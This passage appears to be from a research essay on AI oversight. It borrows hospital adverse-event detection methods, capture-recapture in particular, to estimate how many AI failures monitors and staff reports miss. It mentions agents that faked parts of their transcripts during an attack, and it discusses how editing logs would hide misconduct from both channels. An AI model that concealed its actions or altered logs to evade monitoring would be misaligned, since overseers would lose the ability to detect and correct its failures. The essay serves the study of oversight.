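*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* estimated that a specially assembled group of patients included 75% of the cases of drug-induced kidney injury in France, while the national database of spontaneous reports included 6.1%. The database's figure is not far from the hospital results.

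The main weakness of this method is that it assumes the channels are independent. Suppose that the 150 cases in the example are only the easy ones, and that there are another 150 that neither the monitor nor the staff can recognise. The three counts would still be 90, 20 and 12, so the formula would still give 150, and nothing in the counts would reveal the mistake. But the true total would be 300, so the monitor's recall would be 30% and the staff's less than 7%.

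OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript its employees had flagged is an extreme example. *m* then equals *n*₂, so the formula gives *N* = *n*₁, which would mean the monitor had found everything. GovAI's objection to that report amounts to doubting that the two channels were independent.

The estimate can also be too high if the channels tend to catch different kinds of case. For the monitor and chart review in the study by Jha and colleagues, the formula gives 275 × 398 / 76, or about 1,440 drug injuries, more than twice the 617 found. By that estimate, the monitor caught 19% of the injuries, chart review 28% and staff less than 2%. But the monitor was better at detecting laboratory changes and chart review at detecting symptoms, which would have kept the overlap small and raised the estimate. The true number was therefore probably between 617 and 1,440.

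A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. In the invented example, the estimate would have been 225 if chance had put eight cases instead of 12 on both lists, and 113 if it had put 16 on both.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both channels need a chance to find the same events over the same period, and that period has to be long enough to include slow reports. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported by patients* compared record review with staff reports, complaints and legal claims, and warns that patients may have complained after the study ended. If a study of AI systems ended too early, a monitor that reads logs every night would have an unfair advantage over staff who report late.

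Comparing the two channels also requires a common definition of failure. *Adverse Event Analysis* names inconsistent definitions as a major obstacle to comparing hospital studies, and it describes voluntary reports as most useful for near misses, which a count of injuries leaves out. In an AI deployment, an employee might report an answer that almost misled a customer, while the monitor counts only broken rules. Scoring the employee's report as a false alarm would understate how well staff detect failures.

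During the comparison, staff shouldn't see the monitor's alerts and the monitor shouldn't receive staff reports, because an alert that sends staff to look at a session will inflate the number of cases that both find. In case the monitor finds something dangerous, its alerts could go to a separate team that can stop the system but doesn't tell the staff taking part, and each report could be recorded with the time it arrived. People who don't know which channel a case came from should then decide whether it is real, and match the cases on the two lists.

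Finally, somebody has to look for what both channels missed, usually by examining a random sample in depth. Even that won't find everything, since staff may know of events that left no trace in the records. The fraud figures meet hardly any of these conditions. The 1998 study met most of them, although its in-depth search was one of the methods being compared.

### Volume, novelty and concealment in AI systems

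Structured human review was the best method in both of the main hospital studies, but it doesn't scale to a busy AI system. A reviewer with a list of triggers needs about 20 minutes for an average patient's chart, according to *Adverse Event Analysis*. At 20 minutes each, the 10 million sessions in the earlier example would take more than 3 million hours to read.

Organisations can afford to have staff review a sample of sessions, but this works well only if failures are common. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in a third of hospital admissions, so their 795 records included hundreds of cases. If one AI session in 10,000 contains a failure, a random sample of 795 has about an 8% chance of including at least one. When failures are this rare, software has to read most of the transcripts, so the hospital results for systematic search apply to AI only if a model can read a transcript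 about as well as a trained reviewer reads a chart.

The rate of voluntary reporting is probably low for misaligned AI systems too, and may be even lower than in medicine. Nurses and pharmacists deal directly with the patients and drugs concerned, and many of them have a professional duty of care. An employee who sees only an agent's finished work has fewer chances to notice that something went wrong.

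None of these studies tested the main argument for staff, which concerns failures that nobody has described. Drug reactions, infections and falls are familiar harms, and the triggers exist because clinicians already knew what to look for. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025) says that older detectors, both rule-based and learned, often miss nuanced or novel cases. The staff reports that neither of the other methods matched in 1998 may have involved unfamiliar harms, but the counts don't distinguish those from familiar injuries that the rules missed. The 1998 researchers also had months to adjust their rules to the same kinds of injury. AI systems change faster than the dangers of a common drug, so a deployer may receive a new version of its model before it has finished adjusting its monitor to the old one.

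The hospital results are least useful for systems that conceal what they did, because a drug that damages a patient's kidneys doesn't falsify the blood test that shows the damage. Fraudsters often falsify records, and in that respect they are more like the agents that faked parts of their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. Only 11% of the cases in ACFE's data involved no concealment, and in 28% the perpetrator had altered electronic documents or files. The data include only frauds that were discovered, so the best-concealed cases are missing, as they are from AI incident records.

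Concealment also undermines capture–recapture. If staff and the monitor both rely on a log that an agent can edit, they will find the same unedited cases, and the estimate of the total will be too low. A deployer could reduce this problem by drawing one of the two lists from evidence the agent can't reach, such as customers' complaints, suppliers' invoices or network records that another company holds. Customers and suppliers often provide such evidence in fraud cases.

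But fraud examiners have a source of evidence that AI deployers mostly lack. In 84% of the cases, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as an unusually close relationship with a supplier or a refusal to take holidays. Colleagues can notice these signs without seeing the accounts. An AI agent has no life outside its work for staff to observe, so their tips may well expose a smaller share of AI misconduct than of human fraud.
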